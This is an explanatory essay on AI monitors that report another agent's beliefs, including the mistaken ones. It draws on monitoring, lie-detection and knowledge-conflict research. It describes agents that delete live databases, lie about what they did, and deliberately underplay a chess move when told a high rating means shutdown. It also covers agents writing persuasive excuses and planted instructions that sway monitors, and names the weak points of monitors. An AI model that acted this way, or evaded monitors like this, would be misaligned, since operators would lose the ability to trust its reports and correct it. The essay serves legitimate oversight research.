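# Training AI monitors to report another system's mistaken beliefs without correcting them

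## What a monitor is asked to do when the system it watches is wrong

An AI monitor is a model that observes another AI system, called its subject, and reports on it to people or other software. Many subjects are agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks by running commands, editing files and calling other programs, often with nobody checking each step. Companies, outside testers and governments already run monitors while they train, evaluate and deploy AI systems, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, describes one frontier model watching another as typical.

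Much of this work consists of catching bad actions, and a monitor can flag a suspicious command without any view of what the agent was thinking. But the people who read its reports usually also want to know what the agent believed, such as what it took a file to be or what it thought the user had asked for. A belief here is anything the agent takes to be true, in the sense that its choices depend on it. Using the word this way does not assume that the agent is conscious.

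Questions about the subject's beliefs are easy when those beliefs are correct, because a monitor that reports the truth also reports the belief. When the subject is wrong and the monitor knows better, the monitor is still asked for the subject's answer, not its own. Giving its own answer as if the subject held it is the error of substitution.

### Who reads the reports, and what the monitor sees

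AI companies use monitors on the agents that work inside the company. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes how a monitor reads transcripts of what the agents have already done and flags suspicious activity. Human reviewers then judge what was flagged and decide on a response.

Other monitors step in before a command runs. Anthropic built one, called auto mode, into its coding agent, Claude Code. It became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans on August 14, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that each denial goes first to the agent, with the reason for it, and the agent looks for a safer route. The matter goes to a human only after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. OpenAI's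 *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer chain, with a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation listed before the human response, so a report may pass through several programs before a person sees it.

When people do read, they often read fast. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% refused a plainly dangerous command that had replaced the text of an ordinary prompt, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Approving a prompt is a different task from reading a monitor's report, but an operator who reads that quickly will probably act on the literal wording without working out what the monitor meant.

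How well a monitor can answer a question about what another system believes depends on the evidence it has. OpenAI's paper *Monitoring Monitorability* lists the usual sources: the prompt, the agent's actions, final output and internal activations, and, with newer models, its chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts.

Auto mode's monitor sees only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic's engineers remove the agent's prose because an agent can write persuasive excuses, such as "this target is definitely agent-owned", and they remove tool results because attackers can hide instructions there. When they left both in, the monitor got worse at catching agents that overstepped. Removing both looks sensible for blocking commands, but it makes beliefs harder to report because the monitor has to infer them from what the agent does. For example,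 an agent that deletes something without making a backup probably thinks nobody needs it.

The chain of thought often states the mistaken belief explicitly. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., 2026), a UK AISI study that draws on interviews with 25 experts, rates the chain of thought as the most informative signal monitors currently have, and one under significant pressure. It is also incomplete. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) compares it to the activations at a single layer of a network, which also capture only part of the process behind an answer.

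### The deleted database

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to free up storage. The agent finds a database whose settings file labels it a test copy, concludes that nobody needs it, and starts to delete it. The label is out of date, and the database is live and holds customers' orders. The monitor can detect the mistake because it receives the agent's commands and reasoning along with a current list of the company's live systems, which includes the database.

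This scenario is realistic. Antipov (2026), in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reported that Claude Opus 5 had confused a production environment with a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. Developers also routinely give monitors their own facts about the environment. After the testing firm Apollo Research found attacks that got past auto mode, Anthropic strengthened the monitor mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public.

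Suppose the operator asks the monitor what the agent believes it is deleting, and the monitor correctly answers, "It believes this is a test copy." An operator who already knows that the database is live learns exactly what went wrong, but one who doesn't will take the answer as reassurance and let the deletion run.

Or the monitor might answer, "It is deleting live data", and present this as the agent's own view. The data is live, and the operator will stop the deletion, which matters a great deal. But the operator now thinks the agent knew the data was live. Knowingly destroying customers' orders is a security incident, so the operator cuts off the agent's access, searches its earlier work for sabotage, looks for instructions an attacker may have planted, and perhaps withdraws the model. Meanwhile the stale label remains, and the next agent to read it makes the same mistake.

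If the monitor answers "It believes this is a test copy, and it is mistaken", the operator stops the deletion, fixes the label, tells the agent and lets it continue the rest of the job. The same answer works when the agent reads it, as in auto mode, because it supplies the one fact the agent was missing. The operator needs to know both what the agent believes and whether that belief is true.

A monitor whose only job is to block dangerous actions, such as the deletion, doesn't need to report what the agent believed. Anthropic's account of auto mode lists four causes of such actions: an agent that eagerly goes beyond what the user would approve, an agent that makes an honest mistake (it "thinks a resource is test-scoped when it's shared"), an agent that an attacker has hijacked with planted instructions, and a misaligned agent with a goal of its own. The defence in all four cases is to block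 the action. Afterwards, the operator has to decide whether to retrain a model, hunt for an attacker or correct a label, and that choice depends largely on what the agent believed.

Substitution can also make an agent that deserves suspicion look innocent. In a variant of the example, the agent knows the database is live and deletes it anyway, while the monitor has no list and wrongly believes the label. If the monitor reports its own belief as the agent's, it will describe the deletion to the operator as a harmless clean-up.

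Auto mode's errors suggest that a monitor can see what a command will do and still misjudge what somebody had in mind. When Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, it let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the monitor had correctly recognised the danger but had read an earlier remark or approval as consent to something the user had never agreed to. The sample is small and the errors concern a person's intentions, so they do not measure substitution.

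### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

In the database example, the monitor's better answer comes from its input, the list of live systems. Very often it comes from training instead. A language model is a neural network that uses a huge collection of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. Training adjusts the weights over an enormous amount of text until the predictions are good, and in the process the weights come to store a great deal of information about the world. Weights are also called parameters, so what a model has stored in them, as opposed to what it reads in its input, is called parametric knowledge.

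The same coding agent might write a program on the assumption that Python's `sorted()` function rearranges a list in place, when it actually returns a new list and leaves the original unchanged. The monitor doesn't need a document that mentions this, because the function appears thousands of times in any competent language model's training data. When asked what the agent thinks `sorted()` does, the monitor can therefore describe what the function actually does without looking at the agent.

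A developer can withhold an input, such as the list of live systems, so that the monitor has nothing better to substitute for the agent's belief, but then the monitor can't warn anyone that the belief is wrong. The developer can't withhold parametric knowledge this way, because it is stored in the monitor's weights and always available.

Activations are the lists of numbers that a network computes on the way from a particular input to an output. Unlike weights, they change from one question to the next. *Foundation Models for Oversight*, from Transluce, a research lab that builds tools for examining AI systems, states that changing a subject's input changes its activations, and that its outputs are a function of those activations. If the agent has read the stale label and is acting on it, some trace of "test copy" should be present in its activations as it composes the delete command, whether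 or not it writes those words.

This makes monitors that look inside the subject attractive. The simplest are probes, small classifiers that check the subject's activations for one pattern, and OpenAI uses them as the bottom layer of its internal monitoring. A more ambitious kind is the activation reader, a language model that takes another model's activations as input and describes them in words. Taylor and colleagues found that simple probes were starting to enter production, while more advanced techniques for examining a model's internals remained experimental and too immature for broad safety-critical use. An activation reader also has knowledge stored in its own weights, so access to the subject's internals does not by itself prevent it from reporting that knowledge in place of the subject's belief.

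Fine-tuning is further training of a model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It changes the model's weights, so it affects every later conversation, while an instruction in the prompt affects only the conversations that include it. Developers usually train a monitor by fine-tuning a general-purpose language model that already contains broad knowledge, including the correct facts on most points where the systems it monitors are likely to be mistaken.

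### False, unusual, or unknown to the monitor

In the cases so far, the monitor has been right and the subject wrong, but this isn't guaranteed when a monitor is in use. The monitor can only observe that its answer differs from the subject's belief, which can happen for several reasons.

The belief may be false, like the agent's belief about the test copy. The monitor has good evidence against it and can say so.

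The agent's belief may instead be unusual but possibly true. Suppose the agent traces a fault to a bug in the database software itself. Nearly everyone who blames the database software turns out to have made an error in their own code, but occasionally the software is at fault. The monitor would judge a coding error more likely, but nothing it can see settles the question. "It believes the database software has a bug" is still the correct belief report. The monitor's verdict should be that the claim is unlikely and unconfirmed, since "mistaken" would overstate what it knows.

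The belief may also be true, and the monitor may lack the information to confirm it. Suppose an engineer moved all the customers' orders to a new database ten minutes ago, and the agent learned this from the result of a command. The old database is now disposable. But the monitor cannot see command results and its list is out of date, so it concludes with some confidence that the agent is about to destroy live data. Auto mode has a blind spot of this sort. If an agent acts on "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the monitor cannot tell whether the agent found the name in a query or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in order to shield the monitor from planted instructions.

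The belief report should take the same form in all these cases, and only the verdict should vary. Keeping the report separate from the verdict matters most when the monitor is wrong. If the monitor reports "the agent believes this is a disposable copy, and it is mistaken", the verdict is wrong, but the operator can see that the two systems disagree and can check. If it reports that the agent believes it is deleting live data, the record doesn't show the disagreement, which was the only clue that the agent knew something the monitor didn't. This case may well become more common, because companies have reason to run monitors on cheaper models than the agents they watch, and a more capable agent with more access will more often be the better informed.

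A monitor has to report what the system it watches believes, even when the monitor has the correct answer and the system doesn't. Developers can't solve this by keeping the monitor ignorant, because the operator needs to be warned about the mistake. Nor can they train it to repeat whatever the system writes, because an agent can write one thing and act on another. Language models do substitute their own answers for the system's, both when they read text and when they read activations, and the figures that companies publish about their monitors would not reveal this. GovAI found that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag transcripts constructed to contain an attack, and that OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged. Both figures count flags, so a monitor could score perfectly on either while attributing its own knowledge to every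 mistaken agent.

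## What a faithful report should contain

A faithful report on something the subject believes has a belief report with a level of confidence, the evidence for it, and a truth verdict that the monitor reaches separately. For the agent that is about to delete the customers' orders, the operator would read something like this:

| Part of the report | Content |
|---|---|
| Belief report | The agent believes that the database is a test copy that nobody needs. |
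| Confidence | About 95% that the agent believes this. The agent itself seems almost certain. |
| Evidence | It opened a settings file that labels the database a test copy, repeated the label in its reasoning, and issued the delete command without making a backup. |
| Truth verdict | False. The company's list of live systems, updated this morning, includes the database. |

If the monitor had never seen the list of live systems, only the last row should change. The list is evidence about the database, but the agent hasn't read it, so it doesn't affect what the agent believes.

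Nobody appears to have tested this proposed format on monitors, though most of its parts have precedents in philosophy. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) asked researchers to build "thought logging" systems, which would record an AI system's beliefs and goals as they change. An entry for a belief would give the proposition, how strongly the system believes it, and when. Chalmers took this format from David Lewis's 1974 work on interpreting a stranger. He would also like the log to show the system's reasons. These entries don't record whether the belief is true, so the format proposed here adds the verdict.

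The degree of belief in Lewis's format is the subject's, and it is separate from the monitor's confidence in its report. For example, the monitor might be nearly certain that an agent thinks a database is probably a test copy. A single number would hide this difference. The operator needs to know how sure the agent was, because an agent that deleted the data when it was only 70% sure has a problem that correcting the database's label won't fix.

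*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to calculate a language model's degree of belief in a statement p. You ask the model whether p is the case and compute A / (A + D), where A is the total probability it gives to all the ways of agreeing and D is the total for all the ways of disagreeing. If the model gives 0.6 to "yes" and its equivalents, 0.2 to "no" and its equivalents, and the rest to evasions, its degree of belief is 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75. The method requires access to the model's output probabilities and, according to the paper, fails for a model that lies.

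The evidence row is there because a monitor can be right about a belief without having any grounds for it. In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Tan and colleagues, 2024), 100 people watched a player move through a puzzle with locked doors and keys hidden in boxes, and rated statements such as "The player believes that there is a red key in box 1". When a player who needed a blue key walked past a box, people concluded that the player didn't think the box held one. A computer model that inferred goals and beliefs together from the player's moves had a correlation of 0.92 with people's ratings. An "omniscient observer", which rated a belief statement as true whenever the world was that way, reached 0.64. Every player knew where everything was, so the omniscient observer was always right about what the player believed, but it matched people less well because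 they inferred only what the moves supported. A monitor that answers from its own knowledge would seem just as accurate as the omniscient observer until the subject made a mistake.

### Why the report doesn't contradict itself

The report "The agent believes that this is a test copy, and this is not a test copy" is logically consistent, because the first half describes the agent's belief and the second half describes the database. If B(p) means "the subject believes p", the report has the form "B(p) and not p", which is true whenever the subject mistakenly believes p.

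Nobody can sensibly assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." G. E. Moore pointed out in 1942 that the sentence could still be true, since it often rains without a given person knowing. The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it, so the speaker implies a belief in the first half of the sentence and denies it in the second. This is Moore's paradox, and it disappears when the speaker talks about someone else ("It is raining, but she doesn't believe it") or about the past ("It was raining, but I didn't believe it").

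A monitor's report is about someone else, so the paradox doesn't arise. The monitor asserts its verdict and that the agent holds a certain belief, but it doesn't assert the belief itself. The agent could not file the same report about itself. It can admit that it might be wrong, but it can't sensibly say, "The database is a test copy, and I'm mistaken about that." A full report on a mistake the agent is still making therefore has to come from an observer.

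Language models seem to distinguish, to some extent, between uttering a sentence and vouching for it. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models sentences built from 200 statements in the pattern "p, but I don't believe that". Nearly all the models accepted these less often than ordinary sentences and more often than flat contradictions, as people do. They then changed the setting so that the speaker was reading p aloud from a worksheet and adding a comment. Acceptance of the "p, but I don't believe that" sentences rose by 53 percentage points when the models reasoned first and by 40 when they didn't, compared with 6 and 15 points for ordinary sentences.

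This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the models may just have read about the paradox. Some named Moore in more than 89% of their written reasoning. When the researchers asked the models what they would say in a given state of mind, and separately what state of mind a speaker must be in, the answers often didn't match. The test also didn't involve anyone with a false belief to report. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026) reports that when a user states a false belief, models often fact-check it and fail to acknowledge that the user holds it.

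### What "belief" can mean for a language model

A monitor can look for a subject's belief in what it states, what it acts on and what its activations encode. Attributing a belief is most useful when all three agree, and for capable models they often do.

The best evidence comes from Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026). They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked for 16 outputs, including probabilities, plain decisions and bets. They tried to explain all 16 with a single number per case, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief. If the model had no consistent view of the case, that number would predict very little about the outputs.

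For the most capable models, a belief inferred from some of the answers put the remaining answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Asking one of the best models for a probability captured over 90% of this predictive power. Weaker models were much less consistent, and some changed their decisions when the researchers presented the same choice as a bet. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, likewise found that larger models give more consistent answers when asked about the same belief in different ways.

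One argument against calling any of this belief is that beliefs are supposed to be true, so a false belief is defective in a way that imagining something false is not. Hofweber and colleagues point out that a model's initial training rewards it for predicting text, whether or not the text is true. An internal state that represents the world wrongly but helps to predict the next word isn't defective, so on this argument it isn't a belief. They think later training can change this if it rewards truthful answers and so selects internal states for accuracy. Companies generally do train their agents this way, so the argument probably doesn't apply to many of the subjects that monitors watch.

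In practice, the beliefs may also not last. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (*Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, 2026) found that some lines of conversation led models to reverse or suspend even basic commitments, although some newer models held out longer. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and then asked for a probability. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. A belief report should therefore specify which run of the agent it describes, and at what time. Asking a fresh copy of the same model about the database is not a substitute, because the copy hasn't read the label.

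Philosophers disagree about whether to describe AI agents as having beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents have beliefs on every viable theory that defines belief by behaviour or by how well an outsider can interpret the agent. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, whom the paper discusses, treats anything with only part of a typical believer's profile as a borderline case. Chalmers suggests avoiding the dispute by defining a "generalized" attitude that requires no mind, since even a thermostat represents the temperature as being 60 degrees. This is enough for the operator, who wants to know which label the agent relied on and can leave open whether the agent has a mind.

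Activations raise a different difficulty, which is deciding what counts as a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets four conditions for calling something inside a model a belief. It should be accurate on questions where the model ought to know the answer, stay coherent when a sentence is rephrased or negated, work the same way across subjects, and be used by the model in producing its output. Herrmann and Levinstein recommended looking inside models partly because models then showed so little behaviour. Agents now show much more, which weakens that reason, but the conditions still make sense.

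Accuracy alone is a poor guide to what a probe has learned. Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that other researchers had trained to separate true statements from false ones. When they added negated sentences to the test, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%. The probes had learned something other than truth that correlated with it in the training sentences.

A probe that does track the truth may be even less suitable for a belief report. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared probes with signals from models' outputs on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. At separating correct answers from incorrect ones, the probes scored 0.80 to 0.94 and the output signals scored 0.44 to 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. The paper attributes the gap to models confidently asserting the misconceptions, so that their outputs show what they believe and not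 whether it is correct. If that is right, a monitor that took the probe's reading as the subject's belief would report the truth where the subject acts on a misconception. Substitution produces the same mistake, but here the monitor could make it without any knowledge of its own.

### When words, actions and activations disagree

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared all three signs in one agent, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b. The agent moved through a maze drawn in text, where it had to collect a key and unlock a door. Probes on its activations could tell whether it held the key and whether the door was open with 100% accuracy before it reasoned and about 89% afterwards. They identified its exact position only 35% of the time before reasoning and 13% after.

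In three cases the researchers describe, the agent correctly reported that a wall blocked a certain direction and still chose to move that way. An observer who saw only the move would conclude that the agent thought the way was clear, but it may have had the right information and not used it. The agent's changes of mind about where to go also rarely coincided with changes in its reported beliefs. Of 682 changes of mind, only 14 came with a change in whether any of its six reports about the maze was correct.

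Activations were no better a guide to what drove the agent's choice. When the researchers pushed the activations towards a particular move, the agent chose that move 3.6% of the time, the same rate as with a random push. When they added a statement to its reasoning that another move was correct, the agent usually changed its choice, even if it was already close to certain. The researchers caution that other ways of editing activations might work, and a small model in a maze is very different from a coding agent. Still, a monitor can't assume that the agent is acting on whatever the monitor can read in its activations.

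No single sign of what a model believes is always the most reliable. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compared probes with the answers that models gave when interrupted during their reasoning. When the two disagreed early in the reasoning, the interrupted answer was right more often for DeepSeek-R1, while the probe did better for GPT-OSS. A model's reasoning can also differ from its answer. In 55.4% of the 10,506 cases that *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined, a model acknowledged a hint in its reasoning but left it out of its answer. The reverse happened in fewer than 1 in 200.

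When the signs of a belief disagree, the monitor should report them separately and say which of them, if any, the action seems to have depended on. Suppose the agent writes that the database is a test copy, but quietly exports the orders before it starts deleting. The belief report could read: "It wrote that this is a test copy, but it saved the orders first, which it would have little reason to do with test data. It is unclear what it believes." The monitor should also report lower confidence. It must not settle the disagreement by picking whichever sign matches the truth, because that would again substitute the truth for the agent's belief. This rule follows from using "belief" to mean what an agent's choices depend on, and it has not been tested on monitors.

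### Telling a lie from a mistake

Suppose the agent finishes the job and tells the user, "I removed an unused test copy," which is false. The agent made a mistake if it trusted the label, but it lied if it knew the database was live. A lie contradicts what the speaker believes, so a monitor that compares the statement only with the truth can't distinguish the two cases. A monitor that substitutes its own knowledge for the agent's beliefs does worse, because it assumes the agent knew the data was live, and any statement it recognizes as false will look like a lie.

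To tell the two apart, someone has to find out what the agent believes when it has no reason to hide it. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tried to do this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They asked a model a question neutrally and recorded its answer as its belief. Then they asked again under pressure, such as a role to play or a threat, and looked for answers that contradicted the first. In one setting, a model found the winning move in a chess position, then chose a different one after reading that too high a rating would get it shut down. GPT-5 then reviewed the contradictory answers with full information about the correct ones. The researchers collected about 200,000 labelled examples in 12 settings from eight families of models.

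The review changed about 25% of the labels, which suggests that the distinction is hard even for a judge that has the correct answer. Many of the changes were to cases where a model had seemed to give in to a user's opinion. Some of those models had probably answered at random both times. The judge's instructions may have added to the difficulty, since they said to go by content and not infer intent, but also to excuse honest mistakes.

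The researchers then fine-tuned models from Google's Gemma 3 family to detect lies in transcripts. They scored each detector on how reliably it ranked a lie above a truthful answer, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Fine-tuning raised the score from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data. On other types the score reached only 0.70 to 0.75, hardly better than asking a model that hadn't been fine-tuned, apparently because the detectors had learned what each setting looked like. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 to 0.99 with only a prompt. Models also did better when asked whether "the AI" had lied than when asked whether they had lied themselves, which is encouraging for monitors.

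Hopkins and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model playing a company's spokesperson holds different beliefs while in that role from the ones it states when asked neutrally. If so, a statement it makes in the role can contradict its neutral answer without being a lie, and the neutral answer doesn't show what the model believed when it made the statement.

All of these lies came from pressure that the researchers applied. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) instead studied Chinese models, which their developers train to censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. These models often state falsehoods or refuse to answer, but occasionally they answer correctly. The team had GPT-5.2 generate 960 questions on 12 censored topics, picked the 100 that one censored model answered least accurately,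 and used 90 of these for the test. They collected more than 1,500 facts from an uncensored model, GPT-4.1-mini, had a different model check them, and counted how many the censored models revealed.

Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking revealed 26% of the facts when asked each question ten times. After fine-tuning on general examples of honesty that didn't cover the censored topics, it revealed 73%. The training couldn't have taught it those facts, so the model must already have contained them. When told that another model had written their own answers, the censored models identified the false ones nearly as well as GPT-4.1-mini did. But when asked directly to confess, the smaller model did so more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

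These results show that a model can know more than it states, and that a well-chosen question can elicit some of what it leaves out. They don't show how to find a sincere false belief, because the score counts only true facts. A model that never mentions a fact may be hiding it or may never have learned it. A monitor that ignored the censored model and recited what it knew about Tiananmen Square would get a perfect score. The same worry applies to activation readers, which researchers have also tried on censored models.

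### Eliciting latent knowledge

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a closely related problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The video would look fine, but the system might well represent internally that the diamond is gone. Its developers therefore train a "reporter" to read the system's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

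The developers want a reporter that translates what the system knows into plain language, which Christiano and colleagues call a direct translator. They might instead get a "human simulator", which works out what a person watching the video would think and answers with that. In the theft case, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is there. But developers can only train on questions that people can answer correctly, and both reporters give the same answers to those, so the developers can't tell from good training results which one they have.

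Substitution poses the same difficulty. When the subject is right, a monitor that reads the subject gives the same answers as one that uses its own knowledge, so training on those cases can't distinguish the two. In both problems, the unwanted reporter answers from a view of the world other than the subject's.

A human simulator gives the opinion of a person who knows less than the system, while a substituting monitor gives its own opinion, which may be better than the subject's. In the vault example, the system knows the truth about the diamond, so a faithful translation is also correct. In the database example, the subject is mistaken, so the faithful translation, "test copy", is wrong and the substituted answer is right. A developer who grades answers by whether they are true would therefore catch the human simulator, if somebody checked on the diamond, but would reward the substituting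 monitor.

A monitor could also have both faults. If people label the training examples by guessing what the subject believes, the monitor may learn to predict their guesses. It would then answer "test copy" when asked about the database if it predicted that the same outdated label would mislead those people too, and its answer would match the subject's belief only by luck.

### Dangerous errors, and monitors that are wrong

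An operator might object that a monitor that has identified the data as live should not repeat the claim that it is a test copy. People skim reports, and a downstream program may read only one field. If a wrong impression could cause the company to lose its customers' orders, it seems safer for the monitor to state the truth wherever someone might look.

The truth verdict already provides the warning, and the monitor can put it first, in capitals, with an alarm that stops the deletion. A program that decides whether to block a command should read the verdict and ignore the belief report. The monitor can also raise the alarm without a firm verdict. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that the data is live, it should report that the agent is probably right and still pause the job, because a pause takes a few minutes and the data may be irreplaceable. None of this changes the belief report, which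 the operator will need afterwards to work out what went wrong.

This reply is harder to defend when the monitor is wrong. If the orders have moved to a new database and only the agent knows it, the monitor's verdict will be false and its alarm will stop a harmless job. If the operator checks before overruling the agent, the only result is a delay.

But the monitor's error can also distort its report of the agent's belief. A monitor that is sure the data is live has to explain why a competent agent would delete it, and the obvious explanation is that the agent thinks the data is a test copy. In fact the agent believes that the orders have moved. The monitor has made up a mistake that fits what it saw, rather than substituting its own belief for the agent's. Any observer who infers beliefs from actions runs this risk, because the inference depends on the observer's own assumptions about the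 situation. In the puzzle study, changing only the computer model's starting assumptions lowered its match with people from 0.92 to 0.86.

Keeping the verdict separate protects the belief report from one kind of error but not from another. The evidence row offers some protection. If it reads "Inferred from the missing backup; the agent gave no reason", the operator can see that the monitor guessed the belief, and if the verdict gives the date of the list, the operator knows what to check. If the monitor can see the agent's reasoning, it can quote it instead of guessing.

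The format doesn't help when the monitor and the subject make the same mistake. If both rely on the stale label, the monitor will report the subject's belief correctly but judge it "true", and the deletion will go ahead without an alarm. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they probably share many errors. Catching those errors requires information that neither model has relied on, such as a check of whether customers are still placing orders in the database.

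## How models weigh what they are told against what they know

A faithful monitor has to read something false, recognise it as false, and still report it as what the subject believes. Most of the evidence on whether language models can do this comes from a simpler test. Researchers give a model a text that contradicts what it learned in training (its parametric knowledge), ask a question about the text, and record which of the two the answer comes from.

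Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, asked a model whom the United States fought in the First World War. They gave it a passage about the American declaration of war in April 1917, in which they had replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan". The model answered "Germany". The altered passage is a counterfactual context, and the clash between it and the model's stored answer is a knowledge conflict.

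A model writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time, giving every possible next word a probability. Here, "Germany" gains probability because the model's weights link it to the war, and "Taiwan" gains probability because it appears in the passage where the answer should be. The model usually outputs the more probable word, and it can do so without detecting that the two conflict.

Attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, help determine whether a model gives its stored answer or the one in the passage it is reading. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reviews attempts to trace this process. Early research found some heads that promoted the stored answer and others that promoted the passage's, which suggested that developers could simply suppress the first group. Later research found that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict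 between the two answers changes slightly, so adjusting a single head is not a reliable fix.

The same review separates conflicts between a text and the model's memory from conflicts between two texts. A monitor can face either kind. When an agent misunderstands Python's `sorted()` function, its claim conflicts with what the monitor learned in training. In the database example, the stale label conflicts with the list of live systems, both of which are in the monitor's input. Nearly all the experiments below concern conflicts with memory.

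### Benchmarks that reward opposite behaviour

Longpre and colleagues used a memorization ratio to measure how much models favor remembered answers over those in a passage. They took questions that a model had answered correctly from the original passage, replaced the answer in the passage with a substitute, and asked again. If p_o is the share of questions on which the model still gives the original answer and p_s is the share on which it gives the substitute, the ratio is p_o / (p_o + p_s). A model that gives the original answer 20% of the time, the substitute 60% and something else 20% has a ratio of 0.25.

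In their experiments, the ratio rose with model size. On questions from the training data, it went from under 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion. Adding swapped passages to the training data cut the ratio sharply. The approach led to later training methods such as DisentQA.

Two later benchmarks score models in opposite ways for following a passage that is wrong. *ClashEval* (2024) tested cases where a model's own answer was right and the passage was wrong, and counted taking the passage's answer as a failure. GPT-4o did so 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) told models to use only the passage, so it counted the same behaviour as success. One question asks why a tree branch floats on water, and the accompanying passage claims that wood is magnetic, so the answer scored as correct is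 "wood is magnetic". GPT-4o gave the true answer to 96.3% of such questions when it had no passage, but gave the passage's answer to only 47.5% when it had one.

A monitor has to follow the subject's text when reporting what the subject believes, as FaithEval requires, while resisting that text when judging what is true, as ClashEval requires.

### Why newer results disagree

Recent models follow false text much more readily, at least when the text is short and the instructions are clear. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models 450 factual questions, each with one sentence asserting a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the wrong answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. Without the sentence, these models answered only 52% and 62% of the questions correctly, so in many cases they had little knowledge to override. But they followed the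 sentence just as often on the third of the questions that covered the most famous subjects.

The wording of the task mattered more than anything else Jeripity Venkata tried. When he told the models to use their own knowledge, Claude and GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer in under 8% of cases, but all five models adopted it every time when he told them to use only the document.

The other change was to have the model answer the question before it saw the false sentence. Both models then adopted the sentence's answer only about 85% of the time, and a little over 70% on the most famous subjects. Similarly, a monitor that begins its report with its own answer, such as "the database is live", may be less likely to report the agent's mistaken belief faithfully. It may be safer for the monitor to write the belief report first and for the software to display the verdict at the top. This is an inference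 from question answering and needs testing on monitors.

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, got a much worse result from a model of similar age. They kept only beliefs that a model held consistently across rephrasings of a question, then wrote passages that contradicted those beliefs. One implausible passage attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a dance party. Although told to rely only on the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when an implausible passage contradicted its belief than when the passage agreed with it.

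The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this. Sun and colleagues selected firmly held beliefs, used whole passages, and made the models explain themselves before choosing among four options. Their score also counts every wrong choice, even if it wasn't the model's stored answer. When models only had to copy out the sentence that answered the question, the conflict made little difference. This result gives some support to having a monitor quote the subject before interpreting it.

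A drop in accuracy doesn't by itself show that a model has substituted its own knowledge. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (*MemoReason*, 2026) replaced the people, places, dates and numbers in 100 Wikipedia passages with invented ones, keeping the questions and the reasoning they required the same. All nine models they tested did worse at reasoning about the invented versions, by up to 15.7% on one type of question. But when the models failed, they rarely gave the answer that was correct for the original passage. Familiar material seems to help models reason in some less direct way than by supplying a remembered answer. To measure substitution, researchers have to count how often a model gives its stored answer, as Longpre and colleagues did.

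The opposite problem arises when models don't know enough for a conflict to occur. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, asked nine models to turn small tables of true, false and invented facts into sentences. False facts lowered the faithfulness score by only 0.049 on a scale from 1 to 5. However, the facts came from local Czech and Slovak knowledge, and even the best model could tell the three kinds apart only 54% of the time. Models sometimes corrected facts they knew to be false. For example, Llama 4 Scout was given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain and wrote the real date, 1620, despite instructions to preserve every value exactly.

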